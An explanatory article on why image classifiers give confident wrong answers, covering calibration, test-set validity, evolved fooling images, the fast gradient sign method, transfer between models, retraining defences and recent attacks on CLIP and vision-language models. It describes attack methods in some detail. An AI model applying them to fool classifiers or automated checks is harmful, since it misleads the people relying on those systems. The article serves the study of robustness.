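# Confident wrong predictions of deep networks and what they say about generalisation

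## What do a classifier's confidence and its test score mean?

A neural network that recognises photographs of animals and household objects can also label white-noise static a lion, with a confidence score close to 100%. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such "fooling images" by repeatedly making random changes to static and keeping those that raised the network's score for a class.

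The network was an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It was deep, meaning that it passes the picture through many successive layers of arithmetic. The network's design, AlexNet, had beaten its rivals by about 11 percentage points in a well-known image recognition contest in 2012. The copy that Nguyen and colleagues used ranked the correct label first, out of a thousand, for 57.4% of ordinary photographs.

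The near-100% figure is the network's confidence in a single answer, while the 57.4% is a test accuracy, the share of right answers over a large set of pictures.

### From an image to a confidence

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple fixed function to the sums, such as one that replaces every negative value with zero. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. AlexNet takes in about 155,000 numbers and produces 1,000 logits. A logit can be any size, positive or negative, and the logits need not add up to a fixed total.

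To turn them into something that looks like a set of probabilities, the network applies the softmax function. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, the softmax value for that class is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. Every value comes out positive and together they add up to one. The network's answer is the class with the largest logit. Its confidence, in the usage of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, is the softmax value of that class, which is the largest of them all.

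Suppose there are three classes (lion, library and starfish) and the logits for a picture are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. So the answer is "lion", with a confidence of 0.67. Multiplying the logits by five gives 10, 5 and 0, whose exponentials are roughly 22,026, 148 and 1. The answer is still "lion", but the confidence rises to 0.993.

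Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit would change nothing. Each extra unit of lead over another class multiplies the odds against that class by about 2.7, so a fairly modest lead is enough for high confidence. If all the losing classes tie, a network that sorts digits into ten classes reaches 99.99% confidence once the winning logit leads by about 11.4. With a thousand classes, the lead has to be about 16.1. The probabilities of the listed classes always add up to 100%, whatever the picture shows, so there is no probability left for "none of these" unless the designers add a class for it.

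Training gives some reason to read the softmax values as probabilities. The training program shows the network labelled examples and adjusts its weights to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the softmax value that the network gave to the correct class. Guo and colleagues cite a standard result that this penalty, averaged over the whole population of inputs, is lowest exactly when the softmax values equal the true probabilities of the classes given the input. But an actual network reduces the penalty on a finite collection of examples, and the result does not guarantee that its outputs on other pictures will behave like probabilities.

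A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, which we can check by counting. Of 100 answers given at a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct. With $\hat{Y}$ for the answer, $Y$ for the true label and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means that $\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. Suppose a thousand pictures all produced the logits 2, 1 and 0. The original confidence would match the share of correct answers if about 670 of the pictures showed lions, and the confidence from the multiplied logits would match it if 993 did. We can't tell from the logits alone which confidence is right. Researchers usually summarise the mismatch over many predictions in one number, the expected calibration error.

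A classifier can be perfectly calibrated but useless, such as one that guesses at random among ten equally common classes and states a confidence of 0.1 each time. Calibration is also defined over a particular population of inputs and labels, so a network could be calibrated on photographs and badly miscalibrated on static.

A classifier's confidence matters a good deal in practice. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently tell whether there is an obstruction ahead. In automated diagnosis, a case should go to a human doctor when the network's confidence is low. Both uses depend on the confidence dropping when the network is likely to be wrong.

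### What a test score measures

Accuracy takes no notice of any of this. It only records whether the top answer was right.

To measure it, researchers divide their labelled examples into a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set, which they hold back. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning relies. The test set is needed because a network could get every training example right by memorising the labels. More generally, *Generalization*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the finished model depends on which examples were in the training set, so its error on those examples is a biased estimate of its error elsewhere.

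Three image datasets carry much of the evidence on this subject:

- MNIST consists of handwritten digits; its most common version, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grey square of 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks.
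- ImageNet, in the contest version that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe, has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

Developers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a model. But the ImageNet organisers keep the labels of the test images hidden, and in most papers researchers both develop and test their models on the 50,000 validation images. An "ImageNet test score" in the research literature is therefore usually a score on the validation set.

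What researchers want to know is how a classifier would do on all the pictures it might meet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set this out in two formulas. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution from which labelled examples $(x,y)$ come, and let $f$ be the classifier. The population error is

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq y]\big]$$

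The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ stands for 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the formula gives the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh example. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has the whole distribution. The test error is the same quantity averaged over a test set $S$:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq y]$$

Population accuracy and test accuracy are one minus the corresponding errors. In the ordinary technical sense, a classifier generalises if it does well on new examples from $\mathcal{D}$, and the test score is the evidence for that.

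### When the score can be trusted

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together justify inferring population error from test error: the test data are independent of the model, the examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them.

Size is the easiest to deal with, because the arithmetic is simple. For an error rate $\nu$ measured on $n$ independent examples, the usual 95% interval is approximately

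$$\nu \pm 2\sqrt{\frac{\nu(1-\nu)}{n}}$$

The interval is widest when the classifier is right half the time, and it shrinks as accuracy rises above that. At its widest, it is plus or minus one percentage point with 10,000 test examples and plus or minus ten points with 100, which is too coarse for most purposes. Yadav and Bottou (2019) calculate in *Cold Case* that a 1% error on the MNIST test set means 100 mistakes, plus or minus 20, or 1% plus or minus 0.2 points. On the big image benchmarks, sampling luck might move a score by one point but hardly ever by five.

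It is harder to keep the test set independent of the model over the years. If a researcher trains many models and reports the one with the best test score, the test set has been used to choose the model, and the score will tend to be too high. For example, a thousand programs could each sort 10,000 examples into two equally common classes by flipping coins. Each program has a population accuracy of exactly 50%, but the best of the thousand will typically score about 51.6%, which is outside the interval that the formula gives for a single program.

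Yadav and Bottou apply the simplest correction for this, which widens every interval according to the number of experiments planned in advance. With 50 experiments on the MNIST test set, an error of 2% has a margin of about 0.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for a single experiment. The increase is fairly small because the margin grows slowly with the number of experiments. But researchers look at the last result before deciding what to try next, and the simple correction does not cover experiments chosen that way.

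The remaining condition concerns where the examples come from, and it fails in two ways in MNIST. Yadav and Bottou traced the digits to their writers and found that 4,999 of the 10,000 test digits came from only 48 people. Digits written by the same person resemble one another, so these examples carry less information than the same number from different people would. The effect is probably small, since these digits are very clean and contribute little to the total error.

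The other failure could have occurred with the collection from which MNIST was made. Its training digits came from employees of the US Census Bureau and its test digits from high-school students, whose writing was substantially harder to read. Training a classifier on the employees' digits and testing it on the students' would have introduced a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The creators of MNIST mixed the two groups so that the training and test sets resembled each other. This made the test score a cleaner estimate, but one that applies only to digits from that mixture of writers. Distribution shift can also arise over time. Recht and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were assembled in the late 2000s, and that cars and mobile phones have changed a lot since. An input from an entirely different source, such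 as static shown to a classifier of photographs, is called an out-of-distribution input.

Freiesleben and Zezulka assess ImageNet against the three conditions. They consider it large enough, but regard its independence as compromised because researchers spent years adapting their models to earlier results on the same images. They say the sampling assumption can't be tested directly, and note that the pictures came from web search engines and that the organisers dropped images whose labels annotators disagreed on, which may have skewed the selection. They still judge the inference from an ImageNet score to performance on ImageNet-like pictures to be well supported on the whole, though the reuse of the test images remains a concern.

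They are much more careful about anything beyond that step. To claim that a model will score as well on other image collections, they need further evidence that its performance is stable across collections. A claim that it is good at recognising images in general requires an argument that the thousand classes and the scoring rule capture what people mean by the task. So when all three conditions hold, a test accuracy of 90% supports a claim only about new examples from the same distribution.

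### Two separate doubts

The static lion can raise doubts about both a network's confidence and its reported accuracy. These are separate doubts, because a softmax classifier's confidence can change while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose we multiply all of a classifier's logits by five for every picture. The largest logit remains the largest, so the test accuracy doesn't change, but the confidence rises wherever one class was already ahead. If the classifier was calibrated before, it is now badly overconfident.

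The two doubts also need different evidence. To test a classifier's confidence, one compares it with the share of right answers at each level of confidence and checks what happens to it on unfamiliar inputs. To test its accuracy, one needs labelled examples that played no part in building or choosing the model. Nguyen and colleagues had evidence about confidence, since the networks they tested gave high confidences to pictures that showed nothing recognisable. In their conclusion, they nevertheless raised questions about "the true generalization capabilities" of deep networks. That is a doubt about accuracy, and evidence about confidence supports it only with a further argument.

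## How can a network be made to give a confident wrong answer?

Nguyen and colleagues were following up a discovery from the year before, that a change too small to see could turn a network's right answer into a wrong one. Research on this subject began with these experiments, from 2013 and 2014. They used networks that are small and inaccurate by today's standards, but researchers have since tried the same methods on newer models.

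### Small changes to real images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network answer with that class. Let $x$ be the image, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $r$ the change, and $l$ the wrong class. The problem is then

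$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

where $f(x+r)$ is the network's answer and $m$ is the number of pixel values. The size $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image.

Solving this exactly is hard, so the researchers minimised $c|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$ instead. The second term is the penalty used in training, calculated as if $l$ were the correct label, so reducing it brings the network's answer closer to $l$. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. A larger $c$ keeps the change smaller, and the researchers searched for a value at which the change was small but still altered the answer.

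If a network classifies an image correctly but misclassifies it after a slight change, the changed image is called an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet classify a random selection of photographs as ostriches. Over 64 examples, the average change was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than 1% of the range from black to white.

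Random changes to an image cause far fewer errors than changes chosen to mislead the network. One of their MNIST networks had a test error of 1.64%, and chosen changes averaging 0.058 made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on that network, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%. A small change causes an error only if it moves enough pixels in the right direction, which random noise almost never does.

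Szegedy and colleagues reported error rates and no confidences. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, supplied the confidences, along with a much quicker method of attack. The calculation that tells a training program how the penalty depends on each weight can also show how it depends on each pixel. Their "fast gradient sign method" performs that calculation once and then moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the penalty:

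$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the penalty, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ holds one number per pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether that number is positive or negative. The method moves the image away from the correct class without aiming at a particular wrong one.

A maxout network (a type of deep network then among the best on MNIST) misclassified 89.4% of the MNIST test digits when they were altered with $\epsilon = 0.25$, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the pixel range is visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because each MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. On CIFAR-10, a smaller $\epsilon$ of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%, and the wrong labels received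 an average probability of 96.6%. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change the answer that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, gave for a photograph.

### Images evolved from nothing

An adversarial example still shows the object that it started from. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know what a network would accept if the search didn't begin with a photograph. Their search, an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, works on all the classes at once:

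1. For every class, the program stores the image that has so far received the highest confidence for that class, its "champion".
2. It picks a stored image at random and mutates a copy.
3. It shows the copy to the network and reads off the confidence for each class.
4. The copy replaces the champion of any class for which it scores higher, and the program goes back to step 2.

The program needs only the network's output scores. A single image can become the highest-scoring one so far for several classes, so related classes often ended up with related pictures. In one run, the highest-scoring images for three kinds of lizard looked alike.

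The result depends heavily on how the program represents an image. With the direct encoding, an image is a list of pixel values, 784 for MNIST and three for each pixel in a 256 by 256 image for ImageNet. The values start as random noise. Each value has a 10% chance of mutating at first, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like television static.

The other encoding produces patterns by evolving a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Since the same network computes every pixel, a single mutation can affect the whole picture. Passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell-shaped function makes the left and right sides mirror each other, and passing the vertical coordinate through a sine wave makes the picture repeat from top to bottom. This encoding can produce recognisable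 pictures. People had used it on the website PicBreeder to breed images by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet's labels for these often agreed with the breeders' names for them. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their own search would produce recognisable images too.

The MNIST experiments used LeNet, a small network with an error rate of 0.94%. Within 50 generations, every run with the direct encoding had produced unrecognisable images of all ten digits that LeNet classified with at least 99.99% confidence. The patterns reached a median confidence of 99.99% by generation 200. They contained some traces of the digits. Images classified as a 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those classified as a 2 often had a horizontal bar in the lower half.

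The researchers suspected that MNIST's 60,000 training images were too few and that a network trained on ImageNet would be harder to fool. The ImageNet network was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. The static lion was therefore an exception. Patterns were much more effective, with a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

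The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on the ImageNet validation photographs it classified correctly. A typical evolved pattern therefore scored about as high as a typical correctly classified photograph, so a confidence cut-off could not have removed the patterns without also removing a large share of the correct answers.

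These patterns do contain some features of the classes the network assigns them. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" has red stitches against white, and the "remote control" is covered with rows of buttons. Few people would guess the class, but many can see the connection once they know it. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements from such images, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been adding to it.

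Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to imitate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two ways the many breeds in ImageNet could explain this. The network was trained on more pictures of dogs and cats, so it may be less overfitted to them. Alternatively, the search may struggle to find an image that scores high for one spaniel breed without scoring high for another, which would lower the confidence in each because softmax makes them share the probability.

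Nguyen and colleagues also produced such images without evolution. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and adjusted its pixels by following the gradient of the network's confidence upwards. The resulting images also reached 99.99% confidence, but they looked different from the evolved ones and were mostly unrecognisable.

### Plain random noise

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that finding such inputs took hardly any searching on the smaller datasets. They drew 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise, each with 784 independent random values, and fed them to classifiers trained on MNIST. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those errors. A similar network trained on CIFAR-10 made errors on 93.4% of 1,000 samples, with an average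 confidence of 84.4%.

Depth does not cause this, since softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, gave a confident answer to 59.8% of the noise samples. But a radial basis function network, whose response fades as an input moves away from the examples it has learned, made no such mistakes.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the evolutionary search was "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. The exception matters because Nguyen and colleagues also started from random noise on ImageNet, and after thousands of generations the network still classified most of their static images with low confidence.

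The experiments also differ in two other ways. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, while the MNIST pixels in the same paper's attacks ran from 0 to 1. If the scale was the same in both, about two-thirds of the noise values were outside the range of any real image, so these inputs were more extreme than static on a screen. Nguyen and colleagues also wanted an image for every class, which is harder than getting a confident answer in any class. With noise, 45.3% of the maxout network's false digits were 5s and none were 8s. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 network's false detections were frogs, and none were airplanes, horses, ships or trucks.

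A single gradient step largely fixes the second problem. Goodfellow and colleagues moved each noise sample slightly in the direction that increased the probability of a chosen CIFAR-10 class, and this worked 75.3% of the time on average. The success rate was lowest for airplanes, at 24.7%, but one can try again with another sample. "Overkill" therefore seems fair for small datasets.

### Do the same images fool other networks?

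Images altered to fool one network can also fool others, so an attacker may not need access to the exact network, and a second network may not catch the first one's mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They altered test digits until a network trained on one half misclassified all of them, then showed these digits to two other networks. One was trained on the same half but had layers of different sizes, and it misclassified 26.2% of the altered digits. The other had the original layer sizes but was trained on the other half, and it misclassified 5.9%. Both had error rates of about 2% on the unaltered digits.

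Most of the altered digits did not fool the other networks, but they had been changed only just enough to fool the first. When the researchers enlarged the changes to an average size of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size kept the rates below 3%. Networks with no training images in common evidently still share some weaknesses.

Fooling images can also fool other networks, but often without the extreme confidence. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns on one ImageNet network and showed them to another that differed only in its random starting weights. The two networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, compared with around 0.1% expected by chance. Both were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. Agreement was lower between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the patterns evolved on GoogLeNet, and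 GoogLeNet gave the same label as AlexNet to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet.

A committee of networks can also be fooled. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would get a high average confidence from three networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. For those images, every network's confidence must have been at least 70%. The committee was probably harder to fool than AlexNet alone, since its median confidence was 65.2%, compared with 88.11% for AlexNet.

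Goodfellow and colleagues also fooled networks with small changes to MNIST digits. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. The combined classifier misclassified 91.1% of the digits altered to fool the whole group, and 87.9% of those altered to fool just one member.

### Does retraining help?

An obvious remedy is to train on the images that fool the network. Nguyen and colleagues labelled the patterns that had fooled a network as an extra class of "fooling images" and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. They then repeated the evolutionary search against the new network.

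This failed on MNIST. The cycle continued up to a fifteenth network, by which time the extra class made up about a quarter of the training images. The median confidence of the new fooling images dipped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but recovered each time and ended at 99.15%. The networks' error rates on real digits hardly changed.

On ImageNet, by contrast, one round of retraining lowered the median confidence on fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers had added 9,000 fooling images to the training set, about seven times as many as a normal class has. The retrained network's error rate on the original photographs stayed at 42.6%.

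Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the remedy worked on the harder dataset and failed on the easier one because evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. They have some evidence that the ImageNet network learned to recognise the patterns as a type. When they gave it 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, it assigned 45 of them to the fooling class, although it had never seen pictures like these in training. It seems to have learned what images from this particular generator look like, rather than learning to withhold confidence from anything unfamiliar. If so, images from a different generator might still fool it.

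Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, but adding one fast gradient sign step to the noise still fooled it. They had more success defending against small changes to real digits. Throughout training, they generated new adversarial examples against the network's current weights and trained on them. This "adversarial training" reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network did misclassify an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

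### Can current image models still be fooled?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that open image models can still be fooled in these ways, though the images often fool only one model and partial defences exist.

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the evolutionary experiments on AlexNet and two more recent ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a deeper network of the same general kind as AlexNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them with the type of network also used in language models. The researchers ran each search with roughly the original number of trials, then with many more.

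They also tried a much simpler method, SPOOF, which gave the paper its name. It starts with a black image, picks a pixel and a colour channel at random, and gives that channel a random value. The program keeps the change if the confidence for the target class goes up, and otherwise discards it and tries another. The table gives the median confidence Gupta and colleagues obtained over the 1,000 classes.

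| Search | Trials per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, original length | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Patterns, longer | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Static, original length | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Static, longer | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| Dots on black (SPOOF) | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The AlexNet column shows that the ImageNet network's apparent resistance to static in the 2014 result was mostly due to the short search. Median confidence was 21.59% in 2014 and a similar 25.89% in the new run of the original length, but about six times as many trials raised it to 99.91%.

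The transformer was the easiest of the three to fool with static or dots, despite being the most modern. The final SPOOF images were almost entirely black, with between 1% and 4% of their pixels changed. A starfish is harder to make out in these than in the evolved patterns. Mean confidence for SPOOF was 99.41% on the transformer but only 75.42% on AlexNet and 79.53% on ResNet-50, so SPOOF failed to reach high confidence for a fair number of classes on the two older designs, which the medians don't show.

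Gupta and colleagues also tested retraining, with 10,000 fooling images in an extra class. It stopped static from fooling ResNet-50, where median confidence fell from 79.51% to 2.60%, but had little effect elsewhere. With three times as many trials, SPOOF brought the medians back to between 97% and nearly 100% on all three networks. But Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new network. On AlexNet, retraining the last layer only lowered the median for patterns from 90.81% to 83.97%, compared with the drop to 11.7% in 2014. This suggests that the remedy works only if the earlier layers change too, so the 2025 result does not refute the older one.

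A photograph can also be ruined without changing the network's answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes such images made for ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50. It uses a separate model, CLIP, in place of human viewers to estimate how recognisable the images remained. At the strongest setting, CLIP recognised 33% of the ImageNet pictures, while ResNet-152 still classified 100% of them correctly. With random noise of equal strength, CLIP recognised 61%. CLIP's results are weaker evidence than human judgements would be, particularly as CLIP has weaknesses of its own.

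CLIP belongs to a newer family of models that learn from pictures paired with text. According to *ATAC* (2025), CLIP learned from 400 million such pairs to turn an image and a matching text into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with those of texts such as "a photo of a starfish" and picks the closest. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Developers can choose new classes just by writing new texts.

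This design doesn't protect it from being fooled by nearly blank images. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, ran much the same dot-by-dot search on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, starting from a white canvas. For 94.1% of the ImageNet classes, the finished image matched the text for the intended class better than the text for any of the 999 others, though the search had changed only about 0.3% of the pixel values. The average similarity between image and text was 0.331, compared with 0.267 for real photographs of the class. The same number of dots with random positions and colours did no better than chance.

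The problem also occurs in models trained without language. DINOv3, a 2025 model that learns from images alone, matched 85.8% of the dotted canvases to the intended class, with each class represented by the average embedding of real photographs. The rate was 96.5% for a smaller version and 72.5% for a larger one. These results measure similarity and ranking, not the softmax confidence the models would have given.

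The dotted images made for one version of OpenCLIP worked on another only about 1% of the time, and on DINOv3 even less often. AlexNet and GoogLeNet agreed far more often on evolved patterns, at 17% to 21%, perhaps because patterns contain colours and textures that many networks use, while the dots exploit details of a single model. Mild JPEG compression or a small crop also stops most of the dotted images from working. *FoCLIP* (2025) reports similar fragility in pictures optimised to score high with CLIP for a chosen text. Converting them to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals. An attacker who can send an exact file to a known model therefore has a much easier job than one who has to go through a camera or a website that recompresses uploads.

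Small changes to real photographs can still make CLIP misclassify them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) found that, across 15 datasets, unprotected CLIP classified fewer than 4% of the altered images correctly. Such attacks usually repeat the gradient step many times and pull the image back whenever it differs too much from the original. Adversarial training helps partly. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) lists an adversarially trained version of CLIP that scored 52.75% on clean images and 30.64% under a standard set of attacks, which could change each pixel value by at most 1/255.

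There is less evidence on large models that chat about pictures. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found that two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, answered fewer questions correctly after small changes to the images. Llama's score fell less, but it started lower. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) ran a cruder test on commercial models, asking what was visible in an image without supplying one. From the four options, GPT-5 chose "a person's arm" and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a striped wall. The question implied that there was an image, and the answers came without confidence scores, so this is at most a loose counterpart to the blank canvas.

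## Why are networks confident about inputs unlike anything they were trained on?

Even softmax regression made confident predictions on random noise, so depth can't be the reason. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, which are compatible with one another, and most suggest a testable remedy.

### No option for "none of these"

Softmax must divide all the probability among the listed classes, but that alone doesn't make a network confident. A digit classifier could sensibly respond to static by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, which would require ten nearly equal logits. Ordinary training does nothing to make the logits equal for such inputs, because every training example belongs to one of the classes and the loss falls as the correct class's logit increases relative to the others.

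Goodfellow and colleagues measured how much the forced sharing contributes by replacing the softmax layer of their MNIST network with independent outputs, each giving the probability that one digit is present. Such a network can reject a picture by giving every digit a low probability. The share of random-noise samples that received a confident answer fell from 98.35% to 68%, and the average confidence in those answers fell from 92.8% to 87.9%. Forced sharing therefore explains only part of the confidence, since the modified network could have rejected every noise sample.

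An older remedy is to add an extra "rubbish" output with a constant logit. The network predicts "rubbish" only if all the other logits are below that constant. If static produces a logit of 12 for some class, a rubbish logit of 0 makes no practical difference.

In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) changes the output more thoroughly, by having networks assign belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. Such a network can put most of its belief on "cat or dog" without dividing it between the two. She reports that this detects out-of-distribution inputs better than traditional approaches. But a richer output can help only if the earlier layers respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, and the experiment with independent outputs suggests that they often don't.

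### Each class covers far more than its examples

The leading hypothesis of Nguyen and colleagues is that the region a classifier assigns to a class may be much larger than the part of it that contains real examples. The networks they fooled are discriminative models, which learn the probability of each label given an image. Training places boundaries between the classes, and these boundaries divide up the whole space of possible images.

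Even a small picture, 28 by 28 pixels with each pixel either black or white, can take $2^{784}$ forms, or roughly $10^{236}$. Nearly all of them look like static. A digit classifier learns from a tiny fraction of these images but gives every one of them one of ten labels. An image can lie in the region labelled "3", far from any boundary, without resembling any 3 in the training set.

This explains why a search can find fooling images for so many classes. To explain high confidence deep inside a region, we must also assume that the winning logit's lead keeps growing as an image moves away from the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues observed this in one of their networks. They moved a picture of a 4 by increasing amounts, forwards and backwards, along the direction of a fast gradient sign attack and recorded all ten logits. The logits followed nearly straight lines. The network gave the correct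 answer only in a narrow band around the original picture. Outside it, the wrong answers stayed the same over long stretches and the predictions became extreme.

### Would a model of ordinary images catch the strange ones?

Based on their hypothesis, Nguyen and colleagues suggested using a generative model, which also learns a density $p(X)$ describing how common different images $X$ are. One could then discount the confidence in a label whenever $p(X)$ is low. They could not test this on ImageNet because the generative models of 2014 did not work well on such large images.

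Goodfellow and colleagues found an early sign that a generative model might not be enough. Their attack raised one such model's error rate on MNIST digits from 0.88% to 97.5%. But the attack made only small changes to real digits, so the altered digits might still have a fairly high density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the density idea on foreign images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a generative model that can calculate an image's density exactly, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model would need to store each pixel value, so a lower score means a higher density. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389, so Glow assigned a higher density to the house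 numbers than to new images of the kind it was trained on.

A difference of 1.075 bits per pixel value comes to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values, so a typical house number received a density around $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture. The same thing happened when the researchers trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on MNIST digits (2.958 against 1.833), and when they trained it on ImageNet and tested it on house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect. But Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 pictures.

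Nalisnick and colleagues analysed a restricted type of model mathematically and attributed the gap to the means and variances of the two datasets and to the curvature of the model's density. For example, in a bell curve over 3,072 independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies about 55 units away from it. A dataset whose pictures vary less can therefore lie in a region of higher density than the training data. The nearly black images that fooled recent classifiers vary very little, so a density cut-off could well accept them.

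### Small changes add up in high dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the weighted sums inside a network. Suppose a model calculates a score $w^\top x$ by multiplying each of $n$ inputs by its weight and adding up the results. An attacker may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. The most damaging choice is to add $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative, or $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. Every input then pushes the score in the same direction:

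$$w^\top(x+\eta) - w^\top x = \epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. No other change within the limit can move the score further.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With an average weight of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the step size that fooled GoogLeNet, the score shifts by $0.007 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528$, or about 10.5. In a two-class model, that is enough to raise the probability of the wrong class from 0.7% to 99.6%. On an MNIST digit, which has 784 inputs, the same weights and $\epsilon$ would shift the score by only 0.055.

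Random noise of the same size does far less, because its effects mostly cancel out. If each input moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random and all the weights have the same size, the shift is typically about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.027 in the large picture. The chosen change produces a shift 388 times as large. This matches the experiments in which random noise hardly affected networks that small chosen changes could fool.

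The shift grows in proportion to $n$ only if the average weight stays the same. If weights become smaller as inputs are added, the shift grows more slowly. The formula is also only approximate for a deep network, which is not a single weighted sum, and the gradient takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the approximation is good because designers choose nearly linear components to make networks easier to train.

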